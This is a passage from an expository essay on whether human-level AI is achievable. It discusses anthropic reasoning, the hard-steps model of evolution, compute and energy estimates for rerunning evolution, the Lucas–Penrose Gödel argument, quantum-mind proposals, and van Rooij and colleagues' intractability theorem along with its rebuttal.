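For each possible world $w$, let $P(w)$ be its probability before you take your own existence into account, $N(w)$ the number of observers in the reference class, and $n(w)$ the number in your situation. The two rules weight the worlds as follows:

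$$\text{SSA: } P(w)\times\frac{n(w)}{N(w)}, \qquad \text{SIA: } P(w)\times n(w).$$

Under SSA, heads has a weight of ½ × 10/10 and tails has a weight of ½ × 10/1,000, so heads is 100 times as likely. Under SIA, both have a weight of ½ × 10, so they are equally likely.

The reasoning about the coin also applies to the two hypotheses about evolution. If the reference class is evolved intelligent beings, then in both worlds all of them come from planets where intelligence evolved, however rare such planets are, so SSA leaves the odds unchanged. SIA multiplies the odds in favor of the world where intelligence evolves easily by 10<sup>1000</sup>, because that world has 10<sup>1000</sup> times as many observers like us.

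SIA would therefore rescue the argument almost by itself, because it practically rules out extreme difficulty. It doesn't favour the easiest possible evolution, since then most civilisations would appear earlier in their planets' history than ours did. But SIA rules out extreme difficulty whatever biologists find. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that even if the other evidence favoured extreme difficulty by a trillion trillion to one, a follower of SIA should risk ten billion dollars to win a cent by betting that evolution was not that hard. SIA also implies that if you give any chance at all to there being infinitely many observers like you, you must become certain of it. It would be unwise to rest the case for human-level AI on a rule with these consequences, so the next question is what evidence remains under SSA.

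### Octopuses and crows

Intelligence in animals that are not our ancestors, such as octopuses, is better evidence of how hard intelligence is to evolve. Our existence guarantees that intelligence evolved in our own lineage, but we could exist even if octopuses were not intelligent. Their intelligence therefore suggests that their abilities were not very hard to evolve.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless developed large brains, memory and tool use. Moravec describes a film in which an octopus finds a lobster in a corked fishbowl. After many failed attempts and retreats to its lair, it holds the bowl with three arms and pulls the cork with another.

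The lineages of crows and humans separated about 300 million years ago. Without training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose last common ancestor with us lived about 100 million years ago, use tools and recognise themselves in mirrors.

So evolution got from a worm's nervous system to flexible learning and tool use several times. This counts strongly against the idea that this stretch of the path needed extraordinary luck, though Shulman and Bostrom point out several gaps in the evidence:

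- An octopus brain may work in a way that cannot be extended to human-level intelligence, just as a chess program cannot easily be turned into a general reasoner.
- The shared ancestor may itself have been lucky. It already had neurons, and perhaps some obscure genetic feature that made all the later brains possible. Eyes evolved separately in many animals, for example, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins that the common ancestor already had.
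- No other lineage has reached human level, so the last stretch could still have been very hard.

The last gap weakens the argument less than it seems to. The first species to develop technology tends to take over the planet, and humans have already driven many other species to extinction. A civilisation might therefore be alone on its planet even if another could easily have evolved a few million years later.

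### Carter's hard steps

The physicist Brandon Carter used the timing of evolution to argue that intelligence is rare. Life on Earth took about 4 billion years to produce a civilisation, and the Sun will probably make the planet uninhabitable in roughly another billion. Carter asked how long evolution would take on average to produce a civilisation if the planet stayed habitable forever.

Nobody knows how long evolution usually takes to produce intelligent life. It could be anywhere from millions of years to many times the age of the universe. That time depends on biology, while how long a planet stays habitable depends largely on its star, so it would be a coincidence if the two were close. If evolution were usually much faster than the habitable period, most civilisations would appear early in that period, and ours would be oddly late. The remaining possibility is that evolution is usually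 much slower, and that Earth is one of the few planets where intelligent life evolved in time.

In Carter's model, intelligence evolved slowly because it required a series of hard steps. A step is hard if it would take longer on average than the planet stays habitable, even after its prerequisites are in place. Possible hard steps include the evolution of the first complex cells and the first multicellular animals.

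The economist Robin Hanson compares this to picking locks. In his example, someone has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and the locks would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. Success is very unlikely, but when it happens, the three hardest locks all take about the same time, typically a fifth to a third of an hour. Even a lock that takes a million years on average would take about the same time in a successful attempt, because you would only hear about attempts that finished within the hour.

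The chance of completing $n$ hard steps in time $t$ is roughly proportional to $t^n$. Among planets that succeed within a habitable period $T$, the fraction that have finished by time $t$ is therefore

$$\left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^n.$$

If Earth has 1.1 billion habitable years left out of 5.5 billion, then 80% of its habitable period has passed ($t/T = 0.8$). With seven hard steps, about 21% of successful planets would finish as early as Earth did. With 20 steps, only about 1% would, and with 100 steps, about one in five billion. The habitable period is uncertain. *A Reassessment Of The "hard-steps" Model For The Evolution Of Intelligent Life* (Cowing, 2025) gives a start between 4.5 and 3.9 billion years ago and an end 0.5 to 1.5 billion years from now. Those ranges put the seven-step figure between 10% and 48%.

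This rules out hundreds of hard steps, but it does not limit how hard each one was. The timing would be consistent with a single step that had odds of one in 10<sup>1000</sup>.

The importance of the hard steps for AI depends on where they occurred. If they were in the chemistry of early cells, engineers can skip them, because computers don't need a metabolism. Shulman and Bostrom infer from the model that there was probably at most one hard step in the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. Given this and the evidence from octopuses and crows, the two main places where a hard step could still obstruct engineers are the origin of nervous systems and the final transition from clever animals to people.

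### A history without hard steps

In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Mills, Macalady and colleagues question whether there were any hard steps. They propose that Earth's early surface could not support complex cells, animals or people. Changing conditions opened successive windows of habitability, and each kind of life evolved fairly quickly once it could survive. On this account, humans arrived "on time", neither early nor late.

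If this is right, Carter's argument fails. He ruled out fast evolution because it would make our late arrival surprising, but our late arrival is not surprising if Earth could not have supported us earlier.

Popular Science's *New theory ups the odds that intelligent aliens exist* notes that the work is a qualitative review. Macalady told the magazine that our existence is "probably not an evolutionary fluke". Macalady's co-author Mills is more careful in Smithsonian Magazine's *Intelligent Life May Be More Likely to Exist on Other Planets*, saying only that hard steps "may not actually exist".

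The two models can also be combined. In *Life Without Hard Steps?*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replies that three to nine hard steps explain much of life's history reasonably well, and that fewer would be enough if life spent part of the time waiting for the right conditions. Astronomers may eventually be able to test whether there were hard steps. If there were none, according to Centauri Dreams, telescopes should find planets with the full range of atmospheres that Earth has had.

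Mills and colleagues have removed a reason to think that intelligence is rare, but they have not yet shown that it is common. The selection effect still applies, because people studying Earth's history would find that intelligence evolved here whether suitable conditions lead to it easily or almost never.

### Evolution as a brute-force search

If evolution did not need extraordinary luck to produce human intelligence, engineers could in theory repeat its search on a computer. The computation required would be a rough upper limit on the amount needed to build human-level AI. A smarter method should need less.

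Shulman and Bostrom estimated the required computation by counting neurons. About 10<sup>19</sup> insects are alive at any time, and if each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, 10<sup>5</sup>, they have 10<sup>24</sup> in total. Shulman and Bostrom multiplied this by ten to allow for all other animals. They then calculated that simulating 10<sup>25</sup> neurons through a billion years of evolution in a single year would take 10<sup>31</sup> to 10<sup>44</sup> operations per second. The low end seems to be a mistake, because their inputs give about 10<sup>34</sup>. A year has about 3 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, so the corrected total is roughly 3 × 10<sup>41</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>51</sup> operations. Most of the range comes from uncertainty about how much detail a simulated neuron needs.

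Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, counted the computation in animals' brains more directly. She assumed that the average ancestor was about as complex as a nematode worm, whose nervous system does the equivalent of 10<sup>4</sup> operations per second, and that about 10<sup>21</sup> such animals were alive at any time. Neurons have existed for about 10<sup>16</sup> seconds, so the total is

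$$10^{4}\times 10^{21}\times 10^{16} = 10^{41}\ \text{operations}.$$

Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI with an impact as large as the Industrial Revolution's, using the methods of 2020. She gives only about a 10% chance that it would take more than 10<sup>41</sup> floating-point operations.

The largest training run with a published estimate is that of xAI's Grok 4, which the research group Epoch AI puts at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Cotra's figure is 2 × 10<sup>14</sup> times larger. If the largest training run grows by a factor $g$ each year, the number of years needed to close the gap is

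$$\frac{\log(2\times10^{14})}{\log g}.$$

That is about 20.5 years if training runs grow fivefold a year, 47.5 years if they double every year, and 345 years if they grow by 10% a year. The table shows the same calculation for other targets.

| Operations needed | Fivefold a year | Doubling yearly | 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>31</sup> (a search ten billion times more efficient than evolution) | 6 years | 14 years | 104 years |
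| 10<sup>41</sup> (Cotra's estimate) | 20.5 years | 47.5 years | 345 years |
| 10<sup>47</sup> (a million times more, to allow for luck) | 29 years | 67 years | 490 years |
| 10<sup>60</sup> (simulating the environment atom by atom) | 48 years | 111 years | 805 years |

The third row comes from *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023), which reviews criticisms of Cotra's figure. In one of these, the researcher Ege Erdil argues that selection effects could raise the figure by up to six orders of magnitude, or not at all if the abilities that matter evolved within the last 10 million years. The six-order limit depends heavily on a particular model by Hanson. If evolution needed 10<sup>1000</sup> planets to produce intelligence, every estimate in the table would be far too low.

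### The cost of a world

Cotra's estimate covers brains but not the world they evolved in. Animals evolved in a real environment, whereas engineers would have to use computation to simulate one. Ahuja and Schmidt report estimates by the forecaster Nuño Sempere that seem reassuring. Running the video game Minecraft for a billion years would take about 5 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations, and running a model of Earth's atmosphere would take about 4 × 10<sup>29</sup>, both tiny fractions of Cotra's 10<sup>41</sup>.

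But these figures are for a single copy of the simulation, and one game of Minecraft could not hold 10<sup>21</sup> worms. If each worm needed a world that took as much computation as Minecraft, the total would be about 5 × 10<sup>48</sup> operations, nearly all of them used to simulate the environments. At the extreme, a blogger called Meandering Moose reached 10<sup>60</sup> by counting atoms and assuming one operation per atom per second, but even that is probably too low because atoms interact.

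Shulman and Bostrom doubt that a realistic world is necessary. An environment designed to reward abstract reasoning might well produce intelligence faster than a jungle does, since much of what helps an animal survive there has nothing to do with reasoning. That seems right, but nobody has shown how simple the environment could be.

### Energy

Physics also limits how long this growth can continue. Today's AI chips do very roughly 10<sup>12</sup> operations per joule, so 10<sup>41</sup> operations would take 10<sup>29</sup> joules. By the figures in Ahuja and Schmidt, the Earth receives about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> joules from the Sun each year. The search would use as much energy as the Earth receives from the Sun in 25,000 years.

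Better chips could greatly reduce the energy needed, but only up to a limit. Erdil assumes that each operation erases 100 to 1,000 bits. At Landauer's minimum energy per bit, 10<sup>41</sup> operations would still take 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> joules, or roughly 50 to 500 times humanity's current annual energy use. Reversible computers, which avoid erasing information, could in theory use less. Without them, a full rerun of evolution looks impractical for a civilisation with anything like today's energy supply, so the 20.5-year figure is not a forecast.

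### How wasteful was evolution?

Engineers would not have to repeat all of evolution's work, because most of it had little to do with intelligence. Natural selection favors any traits that help animals reproduce, including better immune systems and thicker shells. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been fatal. Brains use a lot of energy and take a long time to mature, so selection often works against intelligence, especially where animals die young. Shulman and Bostrom think that avoiding this waste could reduce the work by 5, 10 or even 25 orders of magnitude, but admit that they have no good way to tell which.

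Cutting Cotra's figure by ten orders of magnitude, to 10<sup>31</sup> operations, would make the computation feasible, though extremely expensive. It would then take about 10<sup>19</sup> joules on today's chips, or less than 2% of the energy humanity uses in a year.

Some evidence suggests that engineers can develop capable systems with far less computation than evolution used. Cotra points out that training AlphaStar, an AI that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, took less computation than animal brains performed in one second of evolution. If engineers were no more efficient than evolution, AlphaStar should be about as capable as the earliest jellyfish-like animals. By the same count, training Grok 4 took about as much computation as 50 seconds of evolution, yet Grok 4 can write software.

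The comparison makes the engineers look better than they should, because Grok 4 learned from text written by people, whom evolution first had to produce. But engineers trying to build human-level AI have no reason to give up that advantage and start with animals as simple as worms.

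## The argument from Gödel's theorem

Emulating a brain or rerunning evolution on a computer can produce human-level AI only if computers can do what brains do. In *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961), the philosopher John Lucas argued that they can't, claiming that Gödel's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, proves that minds are not machines. Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). Unlike many arguments against AI, it involves a specific task, recognising that a certain statement about numbers is true, which supposedly people can do and no computer can.

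### What Gödel proved

A formal system consists of axioms, which are statements accepted without proof, and rules for deriving further statements from them. Both are precise enough for a computer to check any proof. Peano arithmetic, for example, is a formal system for reasoning about whole numbers. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In ordinary logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent system proves every statement, including 0 = 1.

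In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic cannot prove some true statements about numbers. He gave every statement and every proof a code number, much as a computer stores text as numbers. The system can then check whether a given proof establishes a given statement by doing a calculation on their two numbers. For any such system F, Gödel used this code to build a statement G(F), called the Gödel sentence of F, which amounts to "F cannot prove G(F)".

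Suppose F could prove G(F). Then F could also confirm by calculation that this proof exists, and so prove that G(F) is false, which would make F inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it cannot prove G(F), and since that is what G(F) means, G(F) is true.

A second theorem, that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, follows from the first. *Penrose's Gödelian argument*, the logician Solomon Feferman's review of Penrose's second book, explains that even basic arithmetic can prove the statement "if F is consistent, then G(F)". If F could also prove that it was consistent, it could combine the two to prove G(F), which it cannot do if it is consistent.

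### The argument

Lucas's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose a computer could do all the mathematics people can do. The statements it could prove would then be the theorems of some formal system F.
2. F is consistent, because human mathematical reasoning is consistent.
3. By Gödel's theorem, F cannot prove G(F).
4. People can see that G(F) is true.
5. So people can do some mathematics that the computer cannot, which contradicts the first step.

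Since F could be any system, no computer could equal us. An obvious response is to give the computer G(F) as an extra axiom. Lucas replies that this makes it a different machine with a different Gödel sentence, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* explains. Even a machine with a rule for generating infinitely many Gödel sentences would have another that the rule did not generate.

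Lucas claims only that people beat each machine in one respect. That alone would hardly matter for human-level AI, because a machine that failed only on its own Gödel sentence could still do roughly everything people do. The argument is a serious objection to human-level AI only if the failure reveals a more general gap. Penrose thinks it does, because he believes that people see the truth of Gödel sentences with the same understanding they use in the rest of mathematics, and that no computer has this understanding.

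### Can we see that the sentence is true?

Gödel's proof shows only that if F is consistent, then G(F) is true, and F can prove this conditional too. People have an advantage over F only if they know that F is consistent. Mathematicians are confident that Peano arithmetic is consistent, but a system that captured all of human mathematical ability might be as complicated as a brain. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf objected in 1967 that we might never understand such a system well enough to construct its Gödel sentence. Lucas answered that other mathematicians and computers could help. They might help him construct the sentence, but he would still need a reason to believe that the system was consistent.

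Penrose tried to supply one by arguing that if F captures our reasoning, we must be able to see that its axioms are true and its rules valid, since we would hardly rely on rules we found dubious. We would then know that F is sound, meaning that it proves only truths, and therefore consistent.

Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, replies that F could be a simulation of an entire brain. The simulation would take in a statement, run an enormous calculation, and output "yes" or "no". Logicians can turn any such program into a list of axioms and rules, but a single rule might be as complicated as the original program, and nobody could tell by inspecting that rule whether it always led to truths. Similarly, nobody can tell by inspecting the billions of weights in one of today's neural networks whether its answers in arithmetic will always be right.

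Penrose (1996) accepts that we might run on a sound algorithm whose soundness we cannot see, but he considers it far-fetched. The algorithm would have to handle very subtle mathematics, which was no use to our remote ancestors, so he doubts that natural selection could have produced it. He finds it more likely that selection favoured a general ability to understand. That is reasonable, but such an ability might itself be computational, and his reply only works if you already agree with him that it isn't.

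Gödel more cautiously concluded in a 1951 lecture that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine, or some problems about whole-number equations are absolutely unsolvable. Lucas thinks Gödel rejected the second option, but the philosopher Peter Koellner stresses that Gödel did not claim that his theorems alone show that the mind cannot be mechanised. Feferman's criticism of Penrose is especially telling because Feferman finds a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, yet says Penrose's argument does nothing to support that view.

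### Do we know that we are consistent?

The philosopher Hilary Putnam objected to the second step in conversation with Lucas before the 1961 paper appeared. People may be inconsistent, or they may be consistent but unable to prove it. If we are consistent formal systems, Gödel's second theorem implies that we cannot prove our own consistency.

Lucas admits that people contradict themselves, but he calls these contradictions "mistakes rather than set policies". People usually drop a contradiction when they notice it, whereas an inconsistent machine could prove anything. But our beliefs could contain a contradiction so obscure that nobody ever used it to derive anything. Mathematicians also overlook errors for years. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and nobody found the flaw until Percy Heawood did in 1890.

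Penrose answers that mathematicians can correct such errors, and that his concern is what they could establish in principle. This shifts the argument from actual mathematicians to an ideal one. Human-level AI only has to match actual mathematicians, who never correct some of their errors.

Penrose also has a subtler argument, which does not require anyone to inspect F. In Chalmers's simplified version, I suppose that I am F. I know that I am sound, so F must be sound. F′, which is F plus the true assumption "I am F", must then be sound too. I can therefore see that G(F′) is true. But on my assumption I am reasoning with exactly the resources of F′, which cannot prove G(F′). This is a contradiction, so I am not F.

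Chalmers takes this argument much more seriously and thinks its flaw is the claim that I know for certain that I am sound. He shows that this claim leads to a contradiction even if the mind is not a computer. Gödel's method can produce a sentence S that amounts to "I do not believe S". If I believed S, I would also believe that I believed it, and my beliefs would contradict each other. Since I am certain that my beliefs are consistent, I conclude that I do not believe S. But that is what S means, so I now believe S, and my beliefs contradict each other after all.

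Penrose replies that the paradox arises only if the reasoner may make assertions of any kind, so he restricts the reasoner to statements of the form "this computer program will run forever." Gödel sentences are equivalent to statements of this form, since G(F) is true exactly when a program that searches F's proofs for a contradiction never finds one. For a mind that is not a computer, "I do not believe S" need not be a statement of this form, so that mind could trust itself without paradox.

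This is a good defence of the possibility of a non-computational mind that knows it is sound, but it does not show that we have one. If my mind is a computer program, "I will never assert S" is a statement about what a program will never do, so Penrose's restriction allows it and the contradiction returns. We can avoid the contradiction by denying either that the mind is a computer or that we are certain of our own soundness. Logic alone does not favour either option, but the history of mathematics makes the second seem easier to accept. Penrose warns that science would collapse if mathematical reasoning were unsound, but Chalmers accepts that our reasoning may well be sound and denies only that we can be completely certain of it.

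### Machines that make mistakes

Alan Turing discussed this type of argument before Lucas made it. Turing (1950) considered giving a machine a description of another machine and asking whether the second machine will ever answer "Yes" to any question. Every machine will answer wrongly, or never answer, for at least one such description. Turing pointed out that nobody had proved that human minds are free of such limits. People often give wrong answers too, and a person who shows that one machine is wrong has beaten only that machine, since another might answer correctly.

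The philosopher C. H. Whiteley gave a human example in 1962, the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Everyone else can see that it is true, but Lucas cannot assert it without contradicting himself. It would be odd to conclude from this that Lucas is less intelligent than everyone else.

Turing also distinguished errors of functioning, when a machine breaks down, from errors of conclusion, when it works perfectly and outputs something false. A computer that follows its program exactly can still print "0 = 1". The Lucas–Penrose argument assumes that an intelligent machine's mathematical output has to be consistent, but a machine could guess, make mistakes and revise its conclusions, as people do. Turing went further in a 1947 lecture, saying that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Alan M. Turing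 Quotes*).

Large language models fit this description. Their hardware does the arithmetic correctly, but the models still make false claims. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect FrontierMath score in 2026 is strong evidence against the idea that difficult mathematics requires something no computer has. But the score does not refute Lucas, who could accept that a computer can prove any number of difficult theorems and still insist that it cannot prove its own Gödel sentence.

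### Accurate, trusted and human-level

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, use similar mathematics to prove a narrower result. They consider AI systems that either answer a question or abstain by outputting "don't know", and they define three properties:

- A system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, however often it abstains.
- A group of people trust a system if they assume that it is accurate.
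- A system has human-level reasoning if, for every problem to which a person has a provably correct solution, it has at least some chance of solving the problem too.

The paper proves that no system can have all three properties. One example is the task of deciding whether a computer program always stops. Let A be an AI system that does this, and let P be a program that runs A on P's own code. If A answers "stops", P goes into an endless loop. If A gives any other answer, P stops immediately.

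If A answered "stops", P would run forever and A would be wrong. If A answered "does not stop", P would stop and A would be wrong. An accurate A therefore has to abstain, and then P stops. Anyone who trusts A can follow this reasoning and conclude that P stops, but A cannot give that answer. This sketch assumes that A always finishes and is not random, but the full proof needs neither assumption.

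Engineers could train a new version of A to get P right, but the new version would have its own P. The same problem arises when the question is whether a program stops within a fixed number of steps. For any number T, Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program that does not stop within T steps. People who trust A can prove this in a few lines, but A has to abstain unless it runs for nearly T steps. Panigrahy and Sharan prove a similar result for systems that give probabilities instead of definite answers and only have to be right to within 25 percentage points.

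The theorem does not show that people reason better than AI. The people's proof assumes that A is accurate, so if A is not, they have proved nothing. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that human reasoning is prone to error, so people are not accurate in this strict sense either.

The same trick works on people. Suppose a mathematician, Alice, never makes a mistake, and a program sends her its own code and loops forever if she replies that it will stop. Alice cannot correctly give that reply, but colleagues who trust her can work out that the program will stop once she replies "don't know". By the theorem's standard, Alice does not have human-level reasoning. A second AI system that assumed A was accurate could solve P just as Alice's colleagues can solve her program.

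The definition is also very strict, because a single failure on a strange program disqualifies a system. A machine could fail on P and still do roughly all the cognitive work people do. The theorem is better understood as a limit on guarantees. No AI can match people on every provable problem, never make a mistake, and also be justifiably trusted by them never to make one. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, similarly conclude that the wider family of results that includes Gödel's and Turing's rules out 100% guarantees of security, while assuming throughout that intelligent behaviour is computable.

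### Quantum processes in neurons

If Penrose is right, something in the brain does what no computer can. Ordinary quantum mechanics would not be enough, because a quantum computer can only calculate what a Turing machine can, though it is sometimes much faster. Penrose therefore proposes new physics. In quantum theory a particle can be in a superposition, a combination of several states, and a measurement finds it in only one of them. Penrose thinks that gravity makes superpositions collapse without any measurement, after a time of about

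$$\tau \approx \frac{\hbar}{E_G},$$

where $E_G$ is an energy that measures how much the gravitational fields of the combined states differ, and $\hbar$ is the reduced Planck constant. He suggests that no algorithm can determine the outcome of the collapse. With the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff, he locates the process in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside neurons.

Quantum superpositions are hard to sustain in the brain. Stanley Klein, whose objections the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, points out that the brain is warm and that its proteins can vibrate in an enormous number of ways. Penrose concedes that neurons fire classically, without quantum effects, and Klein objects that Penrose never identifies a change in the synapses that requires quantum mechanics.

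In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark estimated how quickly collisions and electrical forces from nearby particles would destroy superpositions in the brain, a process physicists call decoherence. He got 10<sup>−13</sup> to 10<sup>−20</sup> seconds, while neurons take about 10<sup>−3</sup> to 10<sup>−1</sup> seconds to do anything relevant to thinking. Even the longest-lived superposition would disappear about ten billion times too soon. Hameroff and two colleagues replied in 2002 that Tegmark had not modelled their proposal correctly, and they calculated 10<sup>−5</sup> to 10<sup>−4</sup> seconds. That is much longer but still too short, so the three also proposed ways the cell might shield its microtubules.

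Experiments have not settled the matter. In 2020, physicists working under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy reported that they had not detected the faint radiation predicted by the simplest theory of gravitational collapse. Their result does not rule out theories that predict no radiation. In 2024, another group found that rats given a drug that stabilises microtubules took about a minute longer to lose consciousness under an anaesthetic. This suggests that microtubules may be involved in anaesthesia, but the explanation could be classical rather than quantum.

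Even clear evidence of long-lived superpositions in neurons would not show that the brain does anything non-computable. Behaviour alone could not show it either, because for any finite record of behaviour, some computer program can reproduce it. The philosopher D. Boyer applied this point to people in 1983, arguing that everything a person says and does in a lifetime is finite. Lucas replied that everything a living person could do matters, not just what they end up doing. That is fair, but no experiment can observe everything a person could do. The case would have to rest on a well-tested physical theory that implied non-computable collapse, and no such theory exists.

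## The argument that a human-like mind cannot be learned from data

The arguments from Gödel's theorem and quantum physics are meant to show that a computer could not do what a brain does. But even if the mind is a program, someone has to find that program, and watching what people say and do may reveal very little about it. Turing illustrated the difficulty in 1950 with a program he had written for the computer at Manchester. Using only 1,000 units of storage, it answered any sixteen-digit number with another number within two seconds. He defied anyone to study its replies and then predict its answer to a number they had not tried.

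Trying all 10<sup>16</sup> numbers at two seconds each would take more than 600 million years, so the observer has to work out the rule instead. But a rule that scrambles its input well leaves no visible pattern, which is a property modern encryption relies on.

Turing used the example to defend the possibility of thinking machines. Some people thought humans could not be machines because nobody could state the laws that govern human behaviour. He replied that a thousand years of observation might not reveal the laws of a small computer program either. But the example also casts doubt on recovering the mind's program from human behaviour, which is roughly what AI companies attempt when they train networks on text that people wrote.

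### An engineer with perfect data

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make a far more ambitious version of this argument in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to train an AI that behaves like a person. They intend their "Ingenia Theorem" to prove that no learning method could do this in a realistic amount of time.

They make the task as easy as they can. Ingenia's data consist of situations paired with things people might do in them, with no errors or bias. Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. The group accepts computationalism, which guarantees that a suitable algorithm exists, possibly a fast one. They also assume that human behaviour has a fixed distribution to sample from. Critics who consider behaviour non-ergodic (roughly, too changeable for past samples to be a guide) would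 deny this. They reason that if the task is intractable even under these conditions, the messier one that real engineers face must be at least as hard.

They write each situation $s$ as a string of $n$ binary digits and each behaviour $b$ as a string of $m$ binary digits. $B$ is the set of all possible behaviours, and $B_s$ is the set of those that people might display in situation $s$. A program that picks behaviours at random is right with probability $|B_s|/|B|$. They call the problem AI-by-Learning and define it as follows.

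*Given* an integer $K$ and a way of sampling from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$, *find* a program $L_A \in \mathcal{L}_\mathcal{A}$, with length $|L_A| \le K$, for an algorithm $A \in \mathcal{A}$ that, with probability at least $\delta(n)$, satisfies

$$\Pr_{s\sim\mathcal{D}_n}\left[A(s)\in B_s\right] \;\ge\; \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \epsilon(n).$$

The remaining symbols mean the following:

- $\mathcal{D}$ determines how likely each pair of situation and behaviour is, and $\mathcal{D}_n$ is the version for situations of $n$ digits.
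- $\mathcal{A}$ is the class of algorithms Ingenia considers, and $\mathcal{L}_\mathcal{A}$ is the programming language that describes them. It must be able to express at least simple neural networks or something equivalent.
- $K$ is the amount of memory available for the program.
- $A(s)$ is what the AI does in situation $s$, so the left-hand side is the probability that it does something a person might do.
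- $\epsilon(n)$ is the margin by which the AI has to beat chance, and $\delta(n)$ is the probability that the training works at all. Both must be non-negligible, meaning that for some fixed power $d$ they are at least $1/n^d$ once $n$ is large enough.

These requirements are very weak. Suppose there are 256 possible behaviours, and people might display 16 of them in any situation. Random guessing is then right 6.25% of the time. If situations have 100 digits and the margin is $1/n^2$, the AI only has to be right 6.26% of the time. If $\delta(n)$ is $1/n$, Ingenia's training may also fail 99 times out of 100.

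### Exponential growth

Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size $n$, such as $n^2$. If the number of steps grows exponentially, as $2^n$ does, the method soon becomes useless as $n$ increases. The last column of the table assumes a computer that takes 10<sup>18</sup> steps per second.

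| Digits (n) | n² steps | 2ⁿ steps | Time for 2ⁿ steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,024 | far less than a second |
| 50 | 2,500 | 10<sup>15</sup> | a thousandth of a second |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10<sup>30</sup> | 40,000 years |
| 150 | 22,500 | 10<sup>45</sup> | 3 billion times the age of the universe |

At eight binary digits per character, 150 digits hold only about 19 characters of text. Faster computers barely help, because a machine a thousand times as fast could handle only ten more digits in the same time.

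The theorem is that AI-by-Learning is NP-hard, which means that it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check, such as filling in a giant sudoku. Nobody has found a tractable method for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. This conjecture, known as P ≠ NP, is unproven. The conclusion that Ingenia's task is intractable therefore depends on this conjecture, or strictly on a slightly stronger one that also covers methods using random choices.

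### The proof

The proof starts from a problem that computer scientists already know to be NP-hard. Van Rooij and colleagues call it Perfect-vs-Chance and take it from Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*. Someone can draw samples $(x, y)$ from a distribution, where $x$ is a string of $n$ binary digits and $y$ is a single digit. They also have a size limit $k$ and a promise that one of two things is true:

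1. Some efficient program $M$ of size at most $k$ always predicts $y$ correctly from $x$, so $\Pr[M(x)=y]=1$.
2. No program of size at most $k$, however slow, does noticeably better than tossing a coin. For every such program, $\Pr[M(x)=y]\le \tfrac12 + 1/2^{\,n^{1-c}}$, where $c$ is a constant between 0 and 1.

The extra term in the second case is tiny. If $c$ is ½ and $n$ is 10,000, it is less than 10<sup>−30</sup>. The problem is to decide which case holds. Hirahara proved that this is NP-hard, even though the two cases are so far apart.

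The proof then shows that a fast method for AI-by-Learning would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Suppose Ingenia has a fast learning method.
2. Take any Perfect-vs-Chance problem. Treat each $x$ as a situation and the matching $y$ as the only human-like behaviour in it, and set $K = k$. Random guessing is now right half the time.
3. Run Ingenia's method many times, test each program it produces on fresh samples, and keep the best one.
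4. If the best program clearly beats 50%, answer "perfect". If it doesn't, answer "chance".

If a perfect program exists, Ingenia's method must sometimes produce a program that beats chance. Even if each run succeeded only 1% of the time, the probability that a thousand runs all failed would be about 1 in 23,000. If no program beats chance, the method cannot find one. Running the method repeatedly would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly and almost certainly correctly. But Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard, so if P ≠ NP in the stronger sense, Ingenia's method cannot exist.

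### "Decoys"

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that human-level AI is possible in principle but not feasible. They think it astronomically unlikely that any system built in the next few decades will be anything like a human mind, or even one of its major abilities, such as language or reasoning. They also argue that building the mind one ability at a time would not help, because a tractable way to build and combine the parts would be a tractable way to build the whole.

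In *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), van Rooij and Guest wrote that the Sun would die before anyone created AGI through machine learning. They call existing AI systems "decoys", which seem human in casual tests but fail rigorous ones. They expect such systems to be "wrong in exponentially many situations", however much the systems improve. This is also part of their case against makeism, the view that building cognition is enough to explain it.

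### Some distributions are not ours

The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy found a serious gap in the proof and published his reply in *Computational Brain & Behavior* in 2026. As Guerzhoy explains in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), the proof shows that no efficient learner can handle every distribution that a computer can sample efficiently, but it doesn't show that human behaviour is one of the distributions that learners can't handle.

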